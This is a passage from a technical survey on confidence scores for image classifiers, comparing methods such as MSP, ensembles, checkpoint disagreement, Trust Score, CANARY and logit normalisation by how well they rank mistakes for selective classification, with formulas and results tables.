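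Because the estimates work on small batches, they can also serve as a training loss. The count of mistakes gives a network no useful gradient, so Zhou and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and multiplied each example's loss by its AURC weight. They fine-tuned six networks for 30 epochs in batches of 128. Compared with fine-tuning on plain cross-entropy, the logarithmic version of the weights lowered AURC by 5% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and by 2% to 5% on CIFAR-100. Training with SELE worked about as well, and slightly better for some networks on CIFAR-10, even though SELE estimates AURC poorly. Higher accuracy can also lower AURC, so these reductions alone do not show that the networks became better at ranking their mistakes.

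## Confidence scores computed from an already trained network

Many confidence scores can be computed from a trained classifier without changing its predictions. Those that need the least computation use only the output the network has already produced for an input. Others require running the input through several versions of the network or comparing it with stored training images.

### Scores from a single output

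The MSP keeps only the largest class probability. Entropy uses all of them:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x)$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally, so the confidence score is $-H$. Two other scores are the margin, which is the gap between the two largest probabilities, and the maximum logit. For the earlier example with logits 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 0, the entropy is 1.14 (out of a possible 1.39), the margin is 0.16 and the maximum logit is 2.0. Each score requires one run of the network and a little arithmetic.

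The MSP, margin and entropy can rank the same images differently. Suppose a classifier assigns one image probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and another 0.5, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.167. Both images have the same MSP. The second has the larger margin (0.33 against 0), which indicates higher confidence, but it also has the higher entropy (1.24 against 0.69), which indicates lower confidence. If the probabilities were accurate, the classifier would be wrong half the time on either image, and the MSP would be correct to rank them equally. Entropy and margin can therefore rank mistakes better than the MSP only where the probabilities are inaccurate.

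The choice between MSP and entropy hardly matters when there are few classes. *ShiftGuard* compared them on a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier and found failure AUROCs of 0.9230 and 0.9233, respectively. The two rankings had a correlation of 1.000 to three decimal places, and the 5,000 most confident predictions under each score included 8 mistakes.

The maximum logit depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Adding 3 to every logit raises a maximum logit of 2.0 to 5.0 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The overall level may help detect OOD inputs, but it did not help detect ordinary mistakes in Shin and Kim's tests. On altered ImageNet photographs, the maximum logit had an average failure AUROC of 0.80 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.85 for the MSP. Rescaling the logits before the softmax, by temperature scaling or logit normalisation, can change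 how the MSP ranks inputs.

### Averages over dropout samples and ensembles

A single network can be confidently wrong in a way that a slightly different network would not be. Averaging uses this. If $M$ networks give the probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, the score is the MSP or the entropy of their mean:

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

Suppose five networks classify the same input into one of two classes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and they split three to two. The mean probability of the majority class is $(3 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.1)/5 = 0.58$, compared with the confidence of 0.9 from any single network.

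Monte Carlo dropout creates variants of one network by switching off random units in each run. The network must already contain dropout layers, and each image takes $M$ runs. A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained separately from different random starting weights. It requires $M$ training runs as well as $M$ runs per image, so it is an add-on only in the sense that the original classifier can stay as it is.

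Dropout ranks predictions only slightly better than the MSP does. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage, the share of test images each method could answer at a fixed error rate. At 1% error on CIFAR-10, coverage was 79.1% with the MSP and 79.9% with dropout. Over three datasets and three error rates, dropout's advantage ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from the higher accuracy that averaging can bring, rather than from better ranking.

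### Disagreement among training checkpoints

Many teams save some of the intermediate networks produced during training as checkpoints. Rabanser and colleagues proposed using these checkpoints as a source of network variants that requires no extra training. The idea comes from research on which training images are hard to learn. During training, the predicted class settles early for easy images and keeps changing for hard ones. If the same holds for new images, a late change in the predicted class is a sign that the final prediction may be wrong.

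Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the current form of the method. Let $f_1, \dots, f_T$ be the checkpoints, with $f_T$ the finished classifier. For an image $x$, let $a_t$ be 1 if checkpoint $t$ predicts a different class from the finished classifier, and 0 if it predicts the same one. The instability of the prediction is

$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k} a_t(x),$$

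and the system abstains when $g$ is too high. The exponent $k$ sets how much more a late disagreement counts than an early one, and values from 1 to 3 worked best. With ten checkpoints and $k = 2$, an image that disagrees at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 has an instability of $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14$. An image that disagrees only at checkpoints 7 and 9 has $0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30$.

A simpler score would use only the time of the last disagreement. Rabanser found the sum more reliable because that time varies a lot between training runs.

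The method needs no extra training, but it requires storing the checkpoints and running each one on every image. Between 25 and 50 checkpoints gave good results at all coverages. Ten were enough for a system that rejects no more than 30% to 50% of its inputs. Lower coverages probably need more because $g$ is exactly zero for every image on which all the checkpoints agree, so the score cannot rank those images. More checkpoints break some of these ties.

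Rabanser compared the checkpoint score with the MSP and with an ensemble of ten networks. The values below are selective accuracies, in percent, when the system classifies 80% of the images and abstains on the rest. Food101 contains photographs of dishes, and StanfordCars contains photographs of car models.

| Dataset | Accuracy without abstaining | MSP | Ensemble | Checkpoints | Ensemble with checkpoints |
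|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| Food101 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| StanfordCars | 77.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 89.7 |

The checkpoint score required a tenth of the ensemble's training and performed nearly as well. Rabanser matched the methods' accuracy at full coverage, so the comparison isolates how well they rank predictions by confidence but leaves out the accuracy that an ensemble would normally add.

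The MSP in this comparison may be unusually weak, though. On CIFAR-10 its selective accuracy reached 98.6% at 70% coverage, then stayed between 98.5% and 98.7% as coverage fell to 10%. *ShiftGuard* also trained an 18-layer ResNet to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with a different optimiser and for fewer epochs. Its plain MSP had a selective accuracy of 98.8% at 80% coverage, equal to the ensemble and checkpoints combined, and 99.8% at 50%. *ShiftGuard* trained only one network, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that the training recipe can affect the ranking as much as the extra checkpoints do. The nearly constant selective accuracy below 70% coverage could also occur if many of the highest confidences were tied, which Jaeger and colleagues showed can happen when a computer rounds them to 1.

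According to Rabanser, the checkpoint signal weakens if training converges to almost identical checkpoints, because their predictions rarely differ. It also weakens if the data change during training, because early checkpoints then reflect a different task. A single training run also covers only one region of possible networks, whereas separate runs can end in quite different regions. That may be why combining checkpoints with an ensemble helped.

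### Agreement with nearby training images

The Trust Score uses the training data directly. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the distance from an input to the class the classifier predicted with the distance to the nearest other class:

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

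If an image is at distance 3 from the training images of its predicted class and at distance 6 from the nearest other class, its Trust Score is 2. If the other class is instead at distance 2, the score is 0.67, which means a nearest-neighbour classifier would have disagreed with the network.

Before measuring these distances, the method removes outliers from each class. It finds the distance from each training example to its tenth nearest neighbour in the same class, then drops a chosen fraction of the examples, starting with those that have the largest distances. Otherwise a single mislabelled example could make a class seem close to a new input. The distances can use the raw input or the activations of any layer of the network. The method requires no training, but it has to store the training examples and search them for every new input.

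Jiang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a sufficiently high Trust Score means the prediction probably matches that of the best possible classifier. The prediction can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions $D$ grows. The bound on the error in locating a class's dense region contains a term proportional to $n^{-1/(2D)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Halving this term requires $2^{2D}$ times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many for $D = 5$ and a trillion times as many for $D = 20$. The bound is better if the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, because that surface's dimension then replaces $D$.

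On five small benchmark datasets, the Trust Score identified mistakes with higher precision than the classifier's own confidence did, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or a logistic regression. On images of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, it gave little or no improvement, even after Jiang and colleagues reduced the features to 20 dimensions. On CIFAR-100, they reported an essentially negative result. When they trained a digit classifier to several levels of accuracy, the Trust Score's advantage shrank as the classifier improved.

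*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) computes a confidence score from both the similarity of an example's neighbours and the classifier's output. On credit-card default data, this score generally lowered the confidence of misclassified examples, especially where the neighbours lay close together.

Shin and Kim later tested the Trust Score on five ImageNet networks, each on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. It matched or beat the MSP in only 17 of the 385 comparisons by AUROC, but in 130 by E-AURC. E-AURC gives more weight to confident mistakes, so using neighbours probably helped most among the most confident predictions. The Trust Score's AUROC was as much as 0.13 below the MSP's, which makes it a risky replacement.

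### CANARY: adding what the MSP leaves out

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, from October 2026, adds a neighbour distance to the MSP. They start from the features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 computes 768 features for each image, converts them to logits, and then computes one MSP from the logits. Around any image, the MSP rises fastest in one direction of this 768-dimensional space. Small steps in the 767 perpendicular directions leave the MSP unchanged, to a first approximation. Two images can therefore have the same MSP and quite different features.

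The figure of 767 applies to any smooth score that turns 768 features into one number, including CANARY's, so it is a weaker objection to the MSP than it seems. The variation that the MSP misses matters only if it is related to mistakes, and Shin and Kim treat this as an empirical question.

The many distance scores tested differed in how they represented the features, how they measured distance and which training images they used for comparison. Comparing an image only with training images from its predicted class, rather than with all of them, had the largest effect, raising the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone. Combining the distance with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reduced this advantage to about 0.2 points. The distance mostly measured how clearly the classes separate, which the MSP already reflects.

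CANARY therefore tries to remove the shared part. It takes the features of all correctly classified training images and finds their principal components, the directions in which these features vary most. With $\mu$ the mean feature vector and $V$ the matrix of the top 512 components, the residual of an image with features $\phi(x)$ is

$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)\,(\phi(x) - \mu).$$

For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions. CANARY then measures the distance $d(x)$ from this residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Using neighbours avoids any assumption about the shape of each class, which matters because the residuals were roughly normally distributed in some networks and had many more extreme values in others.

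The distance and the MSP have different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles using correctly classified validation images. The residual score $s_r$ is the share of those images with a larger distance, and $s_m$ is the share whose MSP is no higher. Both are high for typical, confident predictions. The final score is a weighted sum of their logarithms:

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w)\ln s_r(x)$$

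Shin and Kim chose the weight $w$ for each network by maximising failure AUROC on ordinary validation images. The chosen $w$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so the MSP always had the larger weight.

With $w = 0.95$, an image with $s_m = 0.60$ and a very unusual residual, $s_r = 0.02$, has a score of $0.95 \times (-0.511) + 0.05 \times (-3.912) = -0.68$. An image with a more ordinary residual of $s_r = 0.60$ would get the same score if its $s_m$ were 0.50, so the unusual residual has the same effect as lowering the image's MSP by about ten percentiles. With $w = 0.70$, the image with the unusual residual would score the same as one with $s_r = 0.60$ and $s_m = 0.14$.

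### How much CANARY gains

CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 comparisons, though many of the gains were very small. Its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002. The table gives each network's failure AUROC, first for the MSP on ordinary ImageNet images and then as an average over the 77 altered sets.

| Network | MSP, ordinary images | Weight $w$ | MSP, altered images | CANARY, altered images | Gain |
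|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0008 means that, out of 10,000 pairs of a correct prediction and a mistake, CANARY ranks 8 more correctly. AUGRC, a more practical measure, averages the rate of accepted mistakes over all coverages. By this measure, CANARY accepted about two fewer mistakes per thousand images with EfficientNet-B4 (153.3 instead of 155.3) and 0.2 fewer with ViT-B/16.

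Gains over the MSP shrink as it gets better, which Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To rule out differences between types of network, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different final training. The version with an MSP AUROC of 0.8783 gained 0.08 percentage points, and the one with 0.8651 gained 0.42. The second version was the more accurate classifier, so the gain depends on how well the MSP ranks mistakes, not on how many there are. A larger transformer with an even better MSP gained 0.10 points on average but had small losses on 11 of its 77 test sets.

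The count of 382 is weaker evidence than it looks. For each network, 75 of the 77 test sets are altered copies of the same ImageNet validation photographs used to set the percentiles and the weight, so they are far from independent. The copies were made by applying 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. A weight of 0.95 also keeps CANARY so close to the MSP that large losses are unlikely.

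Better evidence comes from ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs. The gain on ObjectNet was zero for ViT-B/16 and 0.0174 for EfficientNet-B4, and no network did worse. The largest average gain on any group of images was 0.0280, for EfficientNet-B4 on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

On CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes had a higher average AUROC than CANARY for both networks tested, and on ResNet-50 CANARY was practically tied with SIRC, which combines the MSP with a feature measure that ignores the predicted class. Both of these scores had larger losses elsewhere, while CANARY rarely made results worse, which is its main advantage.

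One of Shin and Kim's checks raises doubts about their explanation. They varied the number of principal components removed, from none up to 90% of the dimensions, and CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five networks. On Swin-B, where the total gain was 0.0079, it changed by less than 0.001. Removing the components therefore contributes little. Shin and Kim reply that the combination with the MSP makes the shared part harmless whether or not CANARY removes it. If so, the neighbour distance and the weighting account for most of the gain, and the residual mainly saves storage.

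CANARY needs access to the training images, and its stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB for ImageNet with ViT-B/16. Scoring one image adds about 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card. CANARY cannot detect a mistake when the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class, because both the MSP and the distance look normal.

### A feature distance that made detection worse

In November 2026, *ShiftGuard* reported the opposite result with a simpler distance. It standardised each of the 512 features and then measured how far an image was from the average of its predicted class. A logistic regression combined this distance with the MSP and entropy to estimate the probability of a mistake.

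Failure AUROC was 0.9235 for the MSP and entropy combined, 0.8224 for the distance alone and 0.8814 for all three. When the test images were resampled, adding the distance lowered AUROC by between 0.035 and 0.049, so the choice of test images does not explain the drop. Adding the distance mostly worsened the ranking of confident predictions. At 50% coverage, the combination of all three accepted 34 mistakes, while entropy accepted 8. At 90% coverage, the counts were 286 and 281.

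With 250 labelled images for setting a threshold, a classifier using the maximum softmax probability could answer about 71% of the test images with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%. With the three-part score, none of the thresholds tried gave that guarantee.

Neither study tested the other's design, so any explanation of why their results differ is inference. The headroom law offers a partial explanation, because *ShiftGuard*'s MSP already had an AUROC of 0.923 on ordinary images, higher than that of any network in Shin and Kim's study, leaving little to gain. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 0.042. CANARY's removal of principal components is an unlikely reason, since it made so little difference to CANARY.

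*ShiftGuard* suggests that its distance may have been too weak. It represented each class by one average, computed from only 86 to 98 correctly classified images, and so ignored variation within the class. CANARY's distance to the 100th neighbour could not be computed from so few images. However, *ShiftGuard*'s distance had an AUROC of 0.82 on its own, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for CANARY's on ImageNet. The datasets differ, but a signal does not seem to need a high AUROC on its own to be useful in combination with others.

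The way the signals were combined is the more likely cause. *ShiftGuard*'s logistic regression was trained on 1,000 images, 76 of which the classifier got wrong, to give accurate probabilities of error rather than a good ranking. Adding the distance slightly improved its calibration by one common measure but made the ranking worse. CANARY chose its single weight by AUROC, which measures ranking, and could reduce the influence of the distance if the distance did not help.

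The scales may also have mattered. In *ShiftGuard*, the MSP had a mean of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so values of 0.99 and 0.999 were only 0.12 standard deviations apart. An ordinary difference in distance could easily reverse the order of two such images. Percentiles spread these crowded values out. *ShiftGuard* proposes much the same explanation for the mistakes at the confident end, and suggests testing it with a combination based on ranks.

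## Why calibration and outlier detection do not fix the ranking of errors

In most tests, methods that improve calibration or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection left the ranking of a classifier's mistakes almost unchanged or made it worse.

### Rescaling a score

The simplest calibration methods apply a fitted function $g$ to an existing score $s(x)$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the inputs, so the selective risk at each coverage, failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC stay the same.

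Calibration can change greatly while the ranking of inputs stays the same. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raising a perfect confidence score to the power of 1,000. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.00004, which is useless as a probability, but the inputs are still perfectly ordered.

A calibration function that is flat in places can harm the ranking. Histogram binning divides the scores into intervals and replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value. If 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 fall in the same interval, those three inputs become tied. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against binning for selective classification, and cite tests in which it consistently lowered failure AUROC.

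### How temperature scaling can reorder inputs

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number $T$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it on the top class. If $z_1$ is the largest logit, the MSP becomes

$$\text{MSP}_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)/T}}.$$

With two classes, the sum has one term, so the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits and every temperature gives the same ranking. With three or more classes, the temperature also changes how much each rival class counts. Two inputs can then swap places:

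| Class probabilities at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The first input's top probability becomes $0.36/(0.36+0.16) = 0.69$, and the second's becomes $0.3025/(0.3025 + 2 \times 0.0506) = 0.75$. Squaring shrinks the second input's two small competing probabilities much more than the first input's single large one. The two inputs swap ranks at a temperature of about 0.70.

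As $T$ approaches zero, the ranking approaches a ranking by the gap between the two largest logits. As $T$ grows, it approaches a ranking by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. Which ranking is better depends on the network. If the original probabilities were accurate, the prediction on the first input would be more likely to be right, and the swap would make the ranking worse. If the network gave too much probability to unlikely classes, the swap might improve the ranking.

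The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images. This makes the probabilities more accurate on average, but it is not designed to improve the ranking.

### Tests of calibration and OOD methods

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without methods known to improve calibration. They trained each combination three times and ranked the test predictions by MSP. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on three types of network and added OOD detection methods.

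Three of the calibration methods change how the network is trained. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the labelled class to slightly below 1. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. Focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. Among the OOD methods, outlier exposure adds training images from outside the known classes. The others keep the trained classifier and replace its score. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, ReAct limits unusually large activations before the score is computed, and ODIN applies a high temperature and slightly changes the input.

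The 2024 results for ResNet110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Aim | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (MSP) | – | 94.3 | 90.1 | 0.0095 |
| Focal loss | calibration | 93.9 | 90.7 | 0.0099 |
| Mixup | calibration | 94.7 | 86.2 | 0.0163 |
| Label smoothing | calibration | 93.9 | 81.4 | 0.0259 |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 93.8 | 90.0 | 0.0101 |
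| Maximum logit | OOD detection | 94.3 | 85.0 | 0.0149 |
| Energy | OOD detection | 94.3 | 84.7 | 0.0151 |
| ReAct | OOD detection | 94.3 | 79.9 | 0.0177 |
| ODIN | OOD detection | 94.3 | 79.5 | 0.0208 |

The calibration methods did improve calibration. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In the earlier tests of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that mixup reduced this error from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%.

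Focal loss is only a slight exception to the pattern. On one network in the 2024 comparison, its AUROC was half a point above the baseline, but its AURC was slightly worse. On the other two networks, it ranked mistakes worse than the baseline. In the earlier tests, its AUROC was 90.7% against 90.8% for the baseline, and the results varied by about 0.6 points between training runs.

The drop in AUROC also varied by method and dataset. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 84.9% to 82.4%, a much smaller drop than on CIFAR-10, while ODIN lowered it to 69.0%. Mixup lowered it by only 0.3 points and raised accuracy from 73% to about 75%, so AURC improved from 0.0891 to 0.0874. Judged by AURC, mixup gave a better selective classifier than the baseline, even though it ranked errors no better. On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues again found that popular calibration and OOD methods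 predicted failures worse than the baseline.

Temperature scaling lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points in all six combinations of network and dataset when the temperature was fitted on validation images. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 90.8% to 89.2%. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on the test images themselves, which no deployed system could do, AUROC rose by at most 0.24 points.

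### Calibration by lowering confidence

If a network is too confident on average, training that lowers all its confidences can improve its calibration. Zhu and colleagues explain why this may not help identify mistakes by splitting the expected loss of a probability estimate into three parts. Calibration loss measures how far each score is from the actual frequency among inputs with that score. Grouping loss arises when inputs with the same score have different true probabilities. The third part comes from uncertainty that no score can remove.

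Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of sharp scans and 81% of blurred ones, and receives equal numbers of each. A confidence of 0.90 for every scan is perfectly calibrated, because overall accuracy is 90%, but it does not distinguish sharp scans from blurred ones. With squared error as the loss, the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is $0.09^2 = 0.0081$, and the irreducible loss is 0.0819, for a total of 0.0900.

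Now suppose the classifier gives sharp scans a confidence of 0.999 and blurred ones 0.90. Both values are too high, so the calibration loss is 0.0041, but the grouping loss is zero and the total loss is 0.0860. The overconfident score ranks the two kinds of scan correctly and is also the better probability estimate overall.

Low grouping loss does not guarantee a good ranking either. A score that gave blurred scans higher confidence than sharp ones would separate the two groups just as completely, but in the wrong order. A score with neither calibration loss nor grouping loss would rank inputs correctly, because it would equal the true probability that each prediction is correct.

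Zhu and colleagues found that the calibration methods lowered the average confidence of correct predictions during training. Mixup and label smoothing reduced the calibration error over all predictions but increased it over the correct ones. With label smoothing, the confidences of correct and wrong predictions also overlapped more.

If every confidence fell without changing the order, AUROC would stay the same. Since the ranking got worse, the confidence of correct predictions must have fallen relative to that of mistakes, and a tendency to lower all confidences does not explain why.

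### Familiar inputs are not always easy ones

For OOD detection methods, Zhu and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs is not the best rule for rejecting mistakes. Chow's rule answers when the most probable class has a true probability of at least $1-c$. For OOD detection, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that come from the known classes. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best rule accepts an input when

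$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{known classes})}{p(x \mid \text{unknown classes})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

This rule depends on how common the input is among known and unknown classes, not on whether the known classes are easy to tell apart for that input.

Suppose two equally common classes are measured on a single scale and have normal distributions centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half of all inputs are outliers, spread evenly between −10 and 10. At 0, the classifier can do no better than guess between the two classes, so Chow's rule abstains for any rejection cost below 0.5. The density of the known classes there is 0.054, just above the outliers' density of 0.050, so the OOD rule accepts the input. An input at 4 almost certainly belongs to the class centred at 2 if it belongs to a known class, so Chow's rule accepts it. But the density of the known classes there is only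 0.027, below the outliers' 0.050, so the OOD rule rejects it.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low between the known classes and high far outside them. It can therefore detect outliers that lie between the classes, which is why it works as a baseline for both failure prediction and outlier detection, but it misses outliers far outside them.

A measure of familiarity, such as the energy score, can misrank mistakes. An image with logits 5, 5, 0 and 0 has an energy score of 5.70, while one with logits 3, 0, 0 and 0 has a score of 3.14. The first image therefore counts as more familiar, but its MSP is only 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the second. Xia and colleagues also found that energy was much worse than the MSP at ranking mistakes on ImageNet.

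Training for OOD detection can also affect the ranking of errors. Zhu and colleagues argue that training a network to separate known from unknown inputs shrinks the differences in confidence among known inputs. Their results for outlier exposure suggest that the harm varies. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell by 0.1 points with ResNet110 and by 1.7 points with DenseNet.

Energy, maximum logit and ODIN do not change the classifier's predictions. A system can therefore use one of them to screen out unfamiliar inputs and still rank the rest by MSP.

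### How label smoothing damages the ranking

With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, label smoothing trains the network towards $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the labelled class and $\alpha/K$ for each of the others. For four classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0. A network that learned from these targets perfectly would output $(1-\alpha)p_k + \alpha/K$ for a class with true probability $p_k$. This output strictly increases with $p_k$, so the ranking would stay the same. The damage to the ranking must therefore come from inputs that the network fits imperfectly.

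Xia and colleagues traced the effect through the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which determines how each training step changes them. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push on logit $k$ of

$$\alpha\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

For the predicted class, $p_k$ is the true probability that the prediction is correct. Label smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down most when the prediction is likely to be right.

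For example, suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives two images the same MSP, but its prediction is 95% likely to be right for one and 30% likely for the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra push is 0.095 on the top logit of the first image and 0.030 on that of the second, so the reliable prediction loses confidence relative to the unreliable one. The push is proportional to $\alpha$, so stronger smoothing should damage the ranking more.

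To test this, Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch and changed only the smoothing strength. They used two networks for ImageNet and one that labels each pixel of a street scene. Smoothing slightly improved the ImageNet networks' accuracy at full coverage but increased selective risk at lower coverage. When selective risk was limited to 1%, every smoothed ImageNet network had close to zero coverage. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the unsmoothed network misclassified part of a pavement as road, but only the smoothed one did so with high confidence.

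They then mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. At 10% coverage, the ResNet-50 networks made these mistakes on the 9,088 images they accepted:

| Smoothing strength $\alpha$ | Mistakes on photographs | Mistakes on sketches | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
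| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

At its highest strength, smoothing also increased the number of sketches among the accepted images from 1,148 to 2,362. Mistakes therefore increased most on the images the network had learned least about, as the explanation predicts.

The logits provide more direct evidence. Among predictions with similar MSPs, mistakes had larger top logits than correct predictions in the smoothed networks, but about the same top logits in the unsmoothed ResNet-50. This supports the gradient argument but does not prove it, because the gradient describes a single training step, while the ranking depends on the final weights and on images the network was not trained on.

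### Repairing the ranking by normalising the logits

If mistakes have larger top logits at the same MSP, a score that lowers confidence for large logits can move them back down the ranking. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, had already proposed such a score. It subtracts the mean logit $\mu$ from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

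$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k (z_k - \mu)}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent $p$ is the only number to tune, and searching the whole numbers from 0 to 10 is enough. The classifier's predictions do not change.

The softmax depends on differences between logits, while this score depends largely on their ratios. Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 8 for its top two classes and another has 14 and 12, with 998 other logits at zero in both cases. The difference is 2 for both images, and the MSPs are 0.85 and 0.88. But the second-largest logit is 80% of the largest for the first image and 86% for the second. With $p = 5$, the normalised scores are 0.945 and 0.927, so the image with the larger logits now ranks lower.

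Cattelan and Silva tested the score on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to choose $p$ and 45,000 for evaluation. The score clearly outperformed the MSP on 58 of them. The table shows failure AUROC for one network that improved greatly and one that did not, with temperature scaling for comparison.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| MSP, $T$ fitted for calibration | 81.1% | 86.5% |
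| MSP, $T$ chosen for lowest AURC | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Normalised maximum logit | 87.4% | 85.5% |

EfficientNet-V2-XL could not exceed 95% selective accuracy at any threshold in tests by Galil and colleagues. With normalised logits, it reached 98% at 55.3% coverage. Normalisation made the ranking worse on VGG16, so Cattelan and Silva recommend checking the normalised score on held-out images and going back to the MSP if it does not help. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune $p$ almost optimally on ImageNet. The normalised score is not a probability, so its threshold has to be set from data rather than by Chow's rule.

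Cattelan and Silva expected normalisation to correct overconfidence, but their results contradicted this. The networks with very high MSPs tended to rank mistakes well already, and those with more moderate MSPs gained the most from normalisation. They concluded that the problem was underconfidence caused by giving too much probability to unlikely classes. For one EfficientNet, the roughly 900 classes ranked 100th or lower together affected the MSP twice as much as the second most likely class did. Normalisation reduced their combined effect to 2.4% of the second class's.

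Xia and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it gives no reason why correct and wrong predictions should be affected differently. Their account of label smoothing gives one, and also predicts when normalisation will fail. In their experiments, normalisation greatly improved the ranking of errors in networks trained with label smoothing but barely changed it in networks trained without, whose top logits carry no extra information about mistakes. The improvement was incomplete, since many wrongly labelled pixels in one street scene kept their high confidence.

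Label smoothing is common in published ImageNet recipes, including those for EfficientNet, Swin and ConvNeXt. CANARY gained most over the MSP on networks from these three families, so part of its gain may come from repairing damage from label smoothing that normalisation could also have repaired. Galil and colleagues reported that some vision transformers that ranked mistakes especially well were trained with label smoothing, which would count against label smoothing as a general explanation for poor ranking. Xia and colleagues could not confirm from the original papers or code that these models were trained with it.

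### When temperature scaling helps

According to Cattelan and Silva, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted for calibration improved selective prediction for some ImageNet networks and worsened it for others. This seems to conflict with the results on CIFAR, where temperature scaling never helped. Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling can reorder inputs but that the effect is inherently limited. In their tests on CIFAR-100, it improved the calibration of three networks but left their E-AURC almost unchanged.

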